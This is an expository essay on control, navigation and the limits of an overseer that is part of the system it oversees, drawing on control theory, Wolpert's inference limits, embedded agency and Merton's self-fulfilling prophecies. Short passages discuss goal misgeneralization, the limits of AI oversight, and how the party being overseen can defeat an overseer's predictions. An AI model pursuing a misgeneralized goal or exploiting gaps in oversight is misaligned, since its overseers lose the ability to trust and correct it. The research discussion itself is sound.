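# Control and Navigation When the Overseer Is Part of the System

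## What separates control from navigation

Control means making something do what one wants, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees or a car at a steady speed on a hill. Engineers have a well-developed theory of control, which treats the controller and the thing it controls as two separate objects. The controller measures the thing and acts on it. Much of what people try to steer does not fit that theory. Central banks, safety regulators and the bodies that supervise artificial intelligence each watch a *socio-technical system*, which is technology together with the people, organizations and rules that make it work, and each is also one of the organizations in that system. Such a body is an *overseer*, which is a person, institution or machine that watches a system and can act, or cause others to act, on what it sees. When the overseer belongs to the system, its forecasts, measurements and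 rules change the system, and the system also changes the overseer.

Control differs from navigation in the way a thermostat differs from a ship's pilot. A thermostat reads the temperature of a room and switches a heater on or off, and its setting and switch stay the same however hot or cold the room gets. A pilot, a mariner who guides ships through difficult local waters, uses the rudder to steer a ship through a channel with a current to a chosen place. Because the pilot is aboard the ship, the current carries them both, and the pilot has to take every bearing from a drifting deck.

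### The feedback loop

The standard model of control fits on one line:

next state = f(state, action, disturbance)

The *state* is the list of facts that, together with later inputs, determines how the system will behave. For a room, it might be the temperatures of the air and the walls. The action is whatever the controller can set, here the heater. *Advanced Chemical Process Control* (Hovd, 2023) distinguishes such variables from disturbances, which also affect the system but are outside the controller's control, such as the weather or an open window. The function f represents the physics of how heat comes in from the heater and leaks out through the walls.

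A controller seldom sees the state itself. It sees measurements, and *Observer-Feedback-Feedforward Controller Structures in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives these an equation of their own, with an allowance for noise in the sensor. Write x for the state, u for the action, w for the disturbance, y for the measurement, v for the sensor noise and r for the goal, which engineers call the reference. The whole loop is then

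$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t), \qquad y_t = h(x_t, v_t), \qquad u_t = \pi(y_t, r).$$

The controller's *policy* is the rule π that turns a measurement and a goal into an action. *Feedback* means using the measured result of one action to choose the next.

Suppose it is 5 degrees outside. Every ten minutes, the room loses a tenth of the difference between its temperature and the outdoor temperature, and the heater adds 3 degrees when it is on. If the thermostat is set to 20 and the room is at 19, the heater comes on, and ten minutes later the room is at 20.6. The heater then goes off and the room falls back to about 19. If somebody now opens a window and doubles the rate of heat loss, ten minutes of heating raises the room only from 19 to 19.2, so the heater stays on and the temperature rises slowly towards 20. The thermostat doesn't need a window sensor because the temperature reading already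 reflects the window's effect.

The controller and the controlled system affect each other in different ways. Valentin Turchin and three colleagues explained the difference in *Control*, a 1996 entry in Principia Cybernetica, an online encyclopaedia about feedback and control in machines and living things. The controller may change the system in any way, and may even destroy it, but the system can change only the controller's representation of the system. A room, for example, can influence its thermostat only through the temperature reading, and only as much as a change in that reading allows.

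Once the loop closes, the controller and the system form one larger machine. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) shows this for continuous-time systems by replacing the action with the policy, which leaves an autonomous system, $\dot{x} = f(x, \pi(x))$, with no free input. A thermostat is therefore part of a larger system too, so being in a loop cannot be what sets the pilot apart. But $f$ is the same function before and after the substitution. This matters because an engineer can test $f$ with any state and any input, which is all the access the 2022 paper requires, and then design $\pi$, confident that $f$ will not change when the controller goes live.

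### Four assumptions that keep the controller outside

That confidence rests on assumptions so natural for a heater that textbooks rarely stop over them.

The state must not include the controller's own condition. A thermostat's age, its battery level and any record it keeps of yesterday do not affect how fast the walls lose heat. A central bank's credibility, by contrast, helps determine how far prices move when the bank raises its interest rate.

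Control requires that measuring the system not change it, so the measurement function h depends on the state but does not appear in the dynamics f. A thermometer on the wall absorbs far too little heat to cool the room. But a safety regulator who ranks firms by the accidents they report changes the system, because the ranking gives every firm a reason to report fewer.

Nothing in the system may anticipate the policy. The function f takes the action u as input, but not π, the rule that produced the action. Two thermostats with different programs produce the same room temperature at ten past twelve if both switch the heater on at noon. Methods for judging controllers depend heavily on this condition. *Predictive Online Disturbance-Action Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, a 2026 paper, studies systems in which the next state is a fixed linear function of state and action plus a disturbance.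 It scores a controller by comparing its costs with those that rival policies would have incurred. One can calculate a rival's costs from the equation only if the coefficients and disturbances would have been the same under the rival policy. A central bank has no such guarantee, because firms and unions set prices and wages by what they expect the bank to do.

A control system's goal must come from outside the system. A chapter of *The Things We Do*, hosted by Living Control Systems, gives the example of a car's cruise control, where the driver presses a button to make the current speed the target. Winning and Bechtel (2018), in *Rethinking Causality in Biological and Neural Mechanisms*, point out that the Watt governor, the spinning device that held steam engines at a steady speed, had no such setting for its users. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) distinguishes control systems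 from agents by the source of their goals: designers, or a process of selection, build goals into a control system, whereas people credit agents with generating their own. A safety regulator that hires from the industry it supervises, and learns from that industry what is feasible, may come to share the industry's view of how much risk is acceptable.

All four failures bypass the filter that Turchin and his colleagues described. The system affects the controller by routes other than the measurement, through its staff, its reputation or its purposes, and the controller affects the system by routes other than the action. In the equations, f gains extra arguments (the controller's own state, its way of measuring, its policy) and r starts to depend on x. An engineer can then no longer study f first and choose π afterwards, because the choice of π changes f.

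An *outside overseer* is one whose state, measurements and plans an analyst can leave out of a description of the system without significant error. An *embedded overseer* is one whose state, measurements or plans help determine how the system behaves.

### What the pilot controls

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind, defined control in *Elbow Room* (1984), his book on free will, because people who fear determinism often speak as if the past or the environment controlled them. In his definition, A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants B to be in. A must therefore want something, or at least have a setting that functions as a want. B must have a range of states, and A must be able to put B into any state in that range.

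The pilot controls the rudder because the pilot can set it to any angle in its range, which on most ships is about 35 degrees to either side. The pilot doesn't control the current, because the pilot can't bring about any of its speeds or directions. The current doesn't control the ship either. It pushes the ship along but has no preference about where the ship ends up. An older criterion, which *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control* (Winning, 2021) takes from the physicist Donald MacKay, also separates controlling from pushing. Under this criterion, a controlling input determines the form of the output without supplying all of its energy. For example, the pilot's hand supplies almost none of the energy that turns the ship.

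The ship's situation falls between these cases. Suppose the ship heads due north at 8 knots through the water while the current flows east at 2 knots. After an hour the ship is 8 nautical miles north and 2 miles east of its starting point. The compass and a log that measures speed through the water give the same readings as they would in still water, so the pilot needs a bearing on a lighthouse or a satellite fix to detect the drift. The pilot can then head about 14.5 degrees west of north (the angle whose sine is 2/8), and the ship will travel due north over the ground at about 7.7 knots. In one hour the ship can reach any point within 8 miles of a centre that lies 2 miles east of the start. If the current strengthens to 10 knots, the centre moves to 10 miles east of the start, farther than the ship can travel through the water in an hour, so the ship cannot even stay where it is.

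Dennett's definition doesn't specify where A, the controller, stands in relation to the system, but a definition that distinguishes control from navigation must. *Control*, as with a thermostat, is driving a system to a chosen state from a position the system does not affect. *Navigation* is choosing and correcting one's own course inside a moving system, with one's own position among the unknowns. A thermostat needs information only about the room, while a pilot has to learn about both the water and the ship, and can learn about each only through the other. A navigator can also reach the destination without having put the surrounding system into any particular state.

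Navigation at sea is a mild case of the overseer being part of the system, however. The ship's position belongs in the state, but measuring the depth or announcing a course does not change the current. A central bank is a stronger case because its announcements can change the economy it is trying to steer.

### An organizing contrast, and some older words

"Control versus navigation" is a way of arranging the material. The two words are not a settled pair of technical terms, and many specialists would not recognize them as opposites. An engineer can model a ship's position as the state x and the current as the disturbance w, let an autopilot steer, and might add that navigation is only control under uncertainty. The origin of the word "cybernetics" is another reason to doubt a sharp division. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician whose 1948 book launched the field, took its name from the Greek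 *kybernētēs*, a steersman. "Governor", both the politician and the device on the steam engine, comes from the same word through Latin. The science of control is therefore named after someone aboard the ship being steered, and some later cyberneticians, among them Heinz von Foerster and Ranulph Glanville, put the observer back inside the system.

Philosophers have not agreed on definitions of these terms either. According to *The contours of control* (2013), there is no general account of control, only descriptions of specific kinds, such as managerial, executive or attentional control. In *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, Verschure (2026) uses both terms together, calling free will a control interface that agents evolved to navigate social worlds.

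The broadest definition of control comes from recent work on AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The paper distinguishes whoever sets the goals from the system used to reach them, but allows the two to be separate, to overlap or to be identical. A pilot who regularly gets ships into harbour is in control by this definition, whatever the current does. The paper also describes the opposite extreme, a 2025 work by Watson and Brezovec in the tradition of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. In their view, outsiders can only "perturb" a social system and never command it, so a central bank would not control the economy.

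Watson and Brezovec recommend watching how a system works and shaping its conditions instead of controlling it. Chin and colleagues consider the dispute partly one of framing, since these methods look much like indirect control. The methods do overlap, but whether the overseer's own policy belongs among the arguments of f is a factual question. If it does, a forecast that leaves the policy out will go wrong, whether people call the activity control, navigation or attunement.

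### Oversight and control in AI governance

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) draws a different distinction, between control and oversight, two terms that AI regulations often use interchangeably. It cites a study of company boards by Cullen and Brennan (2017), for whom control requires the capacity for direct action, while oversight relies on indirect observation and may or may not lead to intervention. Manheim and Homewood themselves distinguish the two mainly by timing and level. Control happens before or during operation, at the operational level, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or as policy and governance, and detects failures, repairs them or creates incentives to avoid them. The categories overlap because oversight meant to prevent a failure needs some means of control.

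This distinction concerns what an overseer can do and when. An overseer of either kind can be inside or outside the system. The circuit that meters fuel into an engine exercises control from outside. An investigator who reads the flight recorder of a wrecked aircraft exercises oversight, also from outside, because the wreck does not change in response to the investigation. A trader whose large orders move the price of the shares being traded is embedded and exercises control, acting directly and in real time. A regulator that depends on accident reports is embedded and exercises oversight, and Manheim and Homewood mention that firms have incentives to hide failures, or at least not to look very hard for them.

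The two distinctions are related. Manheim and Homewood, citing early results in control theory, observe that controllability depends on a known system and sufficient feedback, and that nobody can design controls to limit failures if the context changes or the scope of action is unbounded. An embedded overseer changes the context by acting in it, so even with excellent instruments, the system is harder to know than in the case of the fuel-metering circuit.

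### Inside to what degree, and for which question

A controller's physical location says very little about whether it is part of the system it controls. A thermostat hangs inside the room it regulates but still counts as outside the system. Winning and Bechtel note that control can come from a separate mechanism or from part of the same mechanism. Control from within is normal in organisms. Winning writes that a human operator usually controls a machine from outside, while a living body has to regulate, repair and rebuild itself from within.

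Where the boundary falls also depends on the purpose of the person drawing it. MIT OpenCourseWare course notes define the environment as everything of interest outside the system, but add that its being external "is not essential". Turchin (1991), in *Control in Terms of Statements and Commands*, gives the example of a driver. If the car and the road together are the system, turning the steering wheel is a direct intervention in it. If the steering wheel is instead treated as a channel of communication, the same movement is a command sent to the road wheels. Manheim and Homewood discuss a factory line where a person rejects faulty products. The inspector can be seen as a separate overseer of an automated process, or as a human in the loop of a single socio-technical system. They leave the choice to management, but insist that it is more than notation, since it can affect how people run the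 line.

Wherever the boundary is drawn, an overseer can be treated as outside the system only if leaving it out causes little error, and the size of that error depends on the question. For example, cells in the pancreas regulate blood sugar by releasing insulin. A physiologist predicting blood sugar in the hour after a meal can treat those cells as a fixed controller and the blood as the system they control. Over ten years this simplification fails, because persistently high sugar damages the cells, which raises the sugar further.

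Scale can have the same effect as time in that example. One household's thermostat has no noticeable effect on the electricity supply, so the householder can plan as if power were always available. A million thermostats programmed to warm their houses at six in the morning together create the peak in demand that the grid operator has to meet. If the operator then raises the price at six, many of them will switch on at five instead.

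## What a part of a system can know about the whole

Engineers can describe a room without including the thermostat's age or battery level, but a description of a system with an embedded overseer has to include the overseer's own condition, because that condition affects what the system does next. The overseer therefore has to know something about itself to know the state of the system. How serious a problem this is depends on how much an overseer needs to know to do its job, which a well-known theorem in cybernetics addresses.

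### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby (1970) set out to show that anyone who wants to regulate something well has to build a model of it.

Their set-up has three parts. The system is in some state S, the regulator takes an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. A regulator does well if its outcomes vary little. Conant and Ashby measure the variation by the entropy

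$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z),$$

which is zero when the same outcome always occurs and grows as the outcomes spread out. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state, so that R = h(S) for some function h. Suppose that a heater on high, medium or low keeps a room at 20 degrees when it is 5, 10 or 15 degrees outside. Then h pairs 5 with high, 10 with medium and 15 with low.

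The proof first shows that all the actions an optimal regulator uses in a given state lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that, in the same state, it sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome z₂. It could then shift its choices towards whichever outcome is already more common overall. That would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, which is impossible if the regulator was already optimal. The regulator can therefore keep one action for each state and drop the others without changing any outcome, which leaves a function from states to actions.

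Conant and Ashby call a successful and efficient regulator a model of its system because the system's states map to the regulator's actions. They concluded that making models, previously regarded as optional, is necessary for this kind of regulation, and that a brain must form models of its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently.

The proof supports much less than that. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that "model" here means only that the action depends on nothing but the state. A device that passed on its input unchanged would qualify, however complicated the system. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the state exactly. In practice, the hard part of regulation is usually working out the state from incomplete evidence, which the theorem doesn't cover. Conant and Ashby themselves note that some optimal regulators are not models,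 though these are all more complicated than they need to be. Their measure of success, low entropy in the outcome, is also odd because it rewards constancy even when the constant outcome is bad. A heater that held the room at 50 degrees every day would have an entropy of zero, the best possible score.

Wentworth also gives conditions under which a regulator must hold a model. Information arrives in two rounds. After the first, the regulator stores a summary. In the second, it learns which problem it faces and must act as well as possible on the summary and the new information. To save storage, the summary should be as small as possible. If the later problems are varied enough, the smallest summary that always suffices is equivalent to the full set of probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the system's possible states after the first round. Similarly, an engineer writing a handover note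 for the night shift doesn't know which alarm will ring, so the note has to include whatever might bear on any of them. An overseer with one fixed task can store far less.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original good regulator theorem with one that covers every good regulator, including an organism that regulates its own body temperature. An observer marks some pairs of agent state and environment state as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good pairs that the combined system never leaves once inside. For each agent state, the observer can collect all the environment states paired with it in that set and treat them as what the agent "believes" about its surroundings. Whenever the agent acts, takes a sensor reading and changes state, its new belief includes every environment state that is still possible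 given the old belief, the action and the reading.

Because the theorem is so general, the model it attributes to a regulator may be trivial. A doorstop counts as a good regulator of a door, but it has only one state, so the belief that an observer assigns to it never changes. The attributed model is more informative for a detective, whose state changes with every clue. Virgo and colleagues also stress that the observer decides where the agent ends, what its goal is and how it achieves that goal.

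Neither theorem requires a regulator to model itself. In Conant and Ashby's version, S is explicitly the rest of the system. In the version of Virgo and colleagues, the model is of the environment even when the agent regulates its own internal state. An embedded overseer may still need a self-model. A central bank choosing an interest rate needs to estimate its own credibility, which consists mostly of other people's beliefs and has to be measured like anything else. Those beliefs depend on how people expect the bank to decide, including how they expect it to use its estimate of their beliefs, so the bank has to model other people's expectations about its own model.

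### Eight states and four readings

Breuer proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995) that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they develop deterministically or partly by chance. In the classical case, this is because whatever an observer knows at a given moment must be recorded in the observer. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (independent ways of varying) than the whole system.

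A three-bit system is enough to show that an observer inside a system cannot always distinguish all of its states. The first two bits belong to the observer, and the third records whether a valve is closed (0) or open (1). The whole system has eight possible states, but the observer's two bits have only four possible values.

| Observer's two bits | States of the whole that fit |
|---|---|
| 00 | 000 and 001 |
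| 01 | 010 and 011 |
| 10 | 100 and 101 |
| 11 | 110 and 111 |

The observer can measure the valve by copying the third bit into the second, so that a second bit of 0 indicates a closed valve and a 1 indicates an open one. But copying overwrites the second bit. The states 000 and 010 both become 000, so the observer learns the valve's position but loses the earlier value of its own second bit. Because the copying mechanism might fail, the state 001 can also occur after the measurement, and the reading 00 again fits both an open and a closed valve. A second copy in the first bit would catch some failures, but the reading 00 could still mean that both copies had failed. The observer can know the valve's position if it assumes that the copying mechanism works, but it cannot also verify that assumption from its two bits.

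The shortfall grows quickly with the size of the system. If the whole system has n bits and the observer has k of them, each reading is consistent with 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ states of the whole on average. For an observer with 10 bits in a 30-bit system, that is about a million states per reading.

Breuer's argument requires something outside the observer. Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, reached a similar conclusion about an observer that examines only itself. The proof is a *diagonal argument*, in which applying a procedure to itself produces a contradiction. Aerts treats an observation as a function that takes the states of the observed thing and the observer and returns yes or no. An observer observes a property perfectly if its answer is right whatever state the thing is in. Such an observer must also be able to run the same test with yes and no exchanged, because an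 answer is uninformative if the observer would have given it either way.

Now suppose the property is being a perfect observer, and the observer examines itself while in the state with the answers exchanged. If it correctly reports that it is not a perfect observer, then it has just observed perfectly and should have reported the opposite. This has the structure of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), and Aerts concludes that no observer can perfectly observe its own state. The proof requires the state with exchanged answers to exist, but an observer without such a state fails Aerts's test for perfect observation anyway. A second observer can check the first, but then nothing certifies the second, and adding a third leaves the third uncertified.

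### The question that defeats every device

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert removed almost all the physics from the argument. He observed that measuring, predicting and remembering share a structure. In each case, someone prepares a device to deal with a question, and the device ends up with an answer.

Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe, each a complete course of events that obeys the laws of physics. An *inference device* is a pair of functions on U. The setup function X gives the device's configuration in a history u, including the question it has to deal with. The answer function Y gives its conclusion in that history, yes or no, and each answer must occur in at least one history. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup x such that

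$$\text{in every history } u \text{ with } X(u)=x:\quad Y(u)=\text{yes exactly when } \Gamma(u)=\gamma.$$

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example with only three histories.

| History | Setup X | Answer Y | Quantity Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | 1 |
| b | 2 | no | 1 |
| c | 1 | no | 2 |

Setup 1 leaves histories a and c, and in both the device correctly answers "Is Γ equal to 1?". Setup 2 leaves only history b, where "no" is the right answer to "Is Γ equal to 2?". The device therefore infers Γ. The definition is generous because it counts even answers that are right by accident.

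Even so, every device has a quantity that it cannot infer, namely its own answer. The proof is short.

1. Let Γ be Y. To infer it, the device needs a setup for the question "Is your answer yes?" and another for "Is your answer no?".
2. Suppose that some setup x works for "Is your answer no?". Then in every history with that setup, the device answers yes exactly when it answers no.
3. At least one history has that setup, since x is one of the device's possible configurations. In that history the device would have to answer yes and no at once.
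4. No such history exists, so no such setup exists either.

A device in a deterministic universe can face a question about the physical future that it cannot be sure of answering correctly, even if the question doesn't mention the device. Each state of the universe at eleven o'clock in which the device shows "yes" leads to a state at noon, and together these noon states form a set. If the device is set up before eleven to answer whether the universe at noon will be outside that set, it cannot be sure of answering correctly. More computing power does not help, and neither does writing the correct answer into the device's program, because the limit applies to the answer the device gives, however it is produced.

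The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect, now known as Laplace's demon, that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore foresee everything. Adding more demons would not let Laplace escape the theorem. Wolpert considers a team in which a second demon handles the question that defeats the first, more demons join as needed, and an "overseer demon" chooses among them. The whole team, including the overseer, is also a device with a setup and an answer, so it too has a question it cannot answer.

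A separate device may be able to infer what the first one cannot. Two devices are *distinguishable* if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Wolpert's second theorem is that two distinguishable devices cannot both infer each other's answers. If they could, device 1 could be set up for "Is device 2's answer no?" and device 2 for "Is device 1's answer yes?". Some history contains both setups, because the devices are distinguishable. In that history, the two answers must differ for device 1 to be correct and match for device 2 to be correct, which is a contradiction.

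A similar problem can arise between an overseer and the people it oversees. Suppose a tax authority audits a firm exactly when it predicts that the firm will cheat, and the firm cheats exactly when it predicts no audit. If both always predicted correctly, a firm that cheated would be audited, because the authority had foreseen the cheating, and would also not be audited, because the firm had foreseen no audit. An honest firm would likewise have to be both audited and not audited. So at least one of them must sometimes be wrong, however good its information.

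Wolpert (2007) also analyzed devices that can err. On his scale, an accuracy of 1 means always right and 0 means no better than tossing a coin. If each of two devices has two equally likely setups, and the devices' setups are independent of each other, the product of their accuracies at inferring each other is at most 1/4. For example, both can reach 1/2 by answering one question about the other device perfectly and guessing at the second, so each is right three times out of four.

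### Control devices

Wolpert treats controlling a quantity separately from inferring it. A device *semi-controls* a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, some setup of the device forces that value. This is close to Dennett's requirement that a controller be able to drive a thing into any of its normal states. Wolpert finds semi-control too weak, because a device could force an outcome without registering that it had done so. A device *controls* a quantity if it can also report correctly on what it forces. For every yes-or-no question about the quantity, and for either answer, some setup makes that answer true and makes the device give it.

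A device that controls a quantity in this full sense also infers it, so Wolpert's two limits on inference also apply to control. No device controls itself, and no two distinguishable devices control each other. Wolpert also shows that if each of two devices semi-controls the other's setup, which is a weaker condition, the two setups are the same apart from their labels. For example, if an agency could put a firm into any configuration it liked, and the firm could do the same to the agency, neither could choose its own configuration independently, and anyone who knew one configuration would know the other.

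The theorem implies that two bodies supervising each other cannot both have guaranteed control over each other's conclusions if they are free to arrange themselves independently. Mutual oversight is still possible, because each may catch many of the other's mistakes and control some of what the other does.

### Predicting one's own choices

Wolpert's proof relies on a question designed to defeat the device. Two older arguments concern ordinary predictions about oneself. The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950) that even a machine that obeys classical physics cannot predict all of its own future. He compared such a machine to Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who takes a year to write up one day of his life and so falls further behind the longer he writes. A machine that describes its own state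 has to record the description, which changes the machine and makes the description out of date.

Donald MacKay made a different point in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). Suppose that brains are entirely mechanical, and that a scientist who can see all of Ann's brain predicts that she will order tea. The prediction is based on the state of her brain before she hears it. If she hears it and believes it, her brain changes, and the description the scientist used is no longer accurate. The scientist can allow for this by looking for a prediction that will come true if Ann believes it. Such a prediction would be a *fixed point*, a forecast that stays correct after people have reacted to it. But because it depends on Ann's belief, she makes no mistake by rejecting it. MacKay concluded that there is no single account of her choice that she would be right to accept and wrong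 to reject. The scientist could still predict her choice perfectly by not telling her the prediction.

The argument is strongest for a complete description of Ann's brain, because her brain has to change as she takes the description in. It is weaker for a coarse prediction. If Ann orders tea every morning whatever anyone tells her, she would be wrong to reject the forecast that she will order tea tomorrow.

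Wolpert regards the earlier work on self-prediction as informal, and he rejects the claim that a prediction cannot take account of the effect of learning it. He is right that a forecaster can include the forecast's own effects. Adaptive controllers, which revise their picture of a system while acting on it, take account of such effects, and so does the standard mathematics of planning a sequence of decisions. This criticism does not refute MacKay's conclusion, because MacKay had already allowed the scientist to include these effects. Popper's regress rules out a self-description that is both complete and current, but it allows a summary that is slightly out of date.

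### Agents smaller than their world

These arguments set limits but don't show how to build a system that works within them. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treat this as a design problem. They compare a person playing a video game with a person living in the world. The player sees the game through a screen and acts on it through buttons, can hold a model of the whole game in mind, and is safe from anything that happens in it. The person in the world has no screen or buttons to mark where the self stops, is far smaller than the world, has to reason about themselves as part of it, and is made of the same kind of material as everything else. Most formal theories of rational choice describe the player. Demski and Garrabrant derive four problems from the difference and regard them as four views of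 a single problem.

In decision theory, an agent chooses by comparing what would happen under each option. If the agent is part of the world, the option it takes is also a fact about the world, which it may be able to deduce from its own design. Demski and Garrabrant's example is a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. So if the agent takes the five, the statement "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true. An agent that acts on what it can prove about itself may be able to use Löb's theorem, a result about proofs that refer to provability, to prove that statement in advance, and then take the five because of it. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids such proofs. Its agents face repeated decisions, test many hypotheses about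 which choices bring the most reward, and follow those that prove reliable. This works for repeated choices but gives little help with one-time choices.

*Embedded world-models.* Many guarantees about learning assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner started with. A learner that is much smaller than the world cannot hold a complete description of it, so all of its complete hypotheses are false. It also cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows. Wolpert (2017) gives the example of someone who learns the product of two huge prime numbers. Standard logics of knowledge imply that this person also knows the two primes, which is absurd. Since 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which a hypothesis may describe only part of how the world behaves. The learner represents the rest by a set of probability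 distributions and plans for the worst of them.

*Robust delegation.* An agent that builds a more capable successor, or becomes more capable by learning, has to decide whether to trust something it cannot predict in detail. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied a version of this problem with language models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. When the training method let GPT-4 disagree with its teacher, it came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. This was far better than its teacher's performance, but worse than GPT-4 could do when trained on correct answers.

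Subsystem alignment is a problem because a part of an agent that plans or searches may pursue something other than the agent's goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes agents trained on a video game in which the coin they had to collect was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still ran competently to the right and often ignored it. They had learned to pursue the wrong thing skillfully, and nobody could have seen that from their scores while the coin stayed in its usual place.

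*Cartesian Frames* (2021), by Garrabrant, Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild, addresses the missing boundary by representing a division between agent and environment as a table. The rows are the agent's options, the columns are the ways the environment might be, and each cell contains the world that results. The same world can have many such tables, so a theorist can compare different ways of drawing the boundary. This is useful when an overseer has no obvious boundary, such as a regulator whose inspectors are on loan from industry. Somebody still has to choose which table to use, and the work of Virgo and colleagues requires a similar choice.

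### How much the limits cost in practice

The main objection to drawing practical lessons from these theorems is that they rule out only perfect and complete knowledge, which no overseer has ever had. A pilot who knows a ship's position to within ten metres can still take it through a channel two hundred metres wide. Wolpert concedes that the limits are often irrelevant, because people usually care about particular quantities rather than all of them, and for any single quantity there is a device that can infer it. Aerts likewise allows that real observers can be right about many properties with high probability.

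Conant and Ashby's function h also supports the objection, because a regulator has to tell two states apart only if they require different actions. In the three-bit example, suppose the observer only has to sound an alarm when the valve is open. It then needs to sort the eight states into only two groups, so one working bit is enough. An observer with 10 bits in a system of 30 may do excellent work if the million states behind each reading all require the same response. The counting argument gives the number of states an observer confuses but doesn't measure the harm that results.

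There is also evidence that good approximate knowledge is attainable. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They also show how to extract the model from the agent's choices, and the model becomes more accurate as the agent performs better or handles more complex goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random, though the model extracted from the random ones is less accurate. It also shows that less general agents already contain enough information for such a model. The error shrinks at least as fast as (log n)/n, where n is the number of steps ahead that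 a goal requires the agent to reason, so going from 10 steps to 100 cuts the bound on the error by a factor of five. This result is related to what Conant and Ashby wanted to show, but it is better supported.

The limits matter more when somebody can gain by exploiting them. A firm that cheats whenever it expects no audit poses a version of the question "Will your answer be no?" If the authority predicts that the firm will comply and so skips the audit, a firm that expects this will cheat and make the prediction wrong. When one side gets better information, the other changes its behaviour, and Wolpert's bound on two devices that infer each other gives some idea of how much accuracy the two can share. Game theorists usually advise the authority to audit at random, so that its audits don't depend on a prediction the firm can defeat.

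The results about world models do not cover that contest. They describe an environment whose next state depends on its present state and what the agent does. Firms also respond to what they expect the tax authority to do, so a model learned under one audit policy may fail as soon as the authority adopts another.

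## Forecasts and policies that people react to

People react to public forecasts much as firms react to the audits they expect. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert K. Merton illustrated this with an invented bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is solvent, but a rumour spreads that it is not. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, which alarms others. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the bank fails within two days.

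A *self-fulfilling prophecy*, in Merton's definition, starts as a false description of a situation and leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was a sound bank that fails because depositors believe a rumor that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. He contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on what astronomers predict. The opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy is a "suicidal prophecy", such as a forecast of heavy traffic that persuades drivers to stay at home. Both kinds of prophecy are examples of *reflexivity*, in which a description or policy changes the thing it is about. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists several later names for Merton's idea, including Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect".

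A self-fulfilling forecast is hard to recognize because it turns out to be accurate. Merton's main example was American trade unions that excluded Black workers, claiming that these workers broke strikes. Exclusion left many Black workers with few jobs except those that employers offered during strikes, so the unions could cite real strikebreaking as evidence. Merton looked at industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers and found that strikebreaking by Black workers had virtually disappeared. An overseer who always acts on the same forecast cannot make this comparison.

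### Forecasts that stay true after publication

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani challenged this argument for forecasts of market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon challenged it for election polls.

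Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the outcome once people have reacted to it. The forecast is correct if P = R(P), and P is then called a fixed point of R. Both papers showed that a fixed point exists if the outcome stays within limits and R is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

The proof is simple for a single number, such as a candidate's share of the vote. If the forecast is 0%, the outcome cannot be lower, and if it is 100%, the outcome cannot be higher. The gap R(P) − P therefore goes from zero or above to zero or below as the forecast rises from 0 to 100. If the gap changes without jumps, it must equal zero somewhere in that range. For several quantities at once, the papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the same idea to more dimensions.

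Suppose a candidate would win 52% of the vote if nobody published a poll, but loses 0.4 points for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%, because some supporters stop bothering to vote. If a pollster publishes 52%, the candidate will get 51.2%, whereas a published forecast of 51.4% will produce a result of about 51.4%. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, report that researchers disagree about how strongly real polls produce either the "bandwagon effect", which helps the leader, or the "underdog effect", which helps whoever trails.

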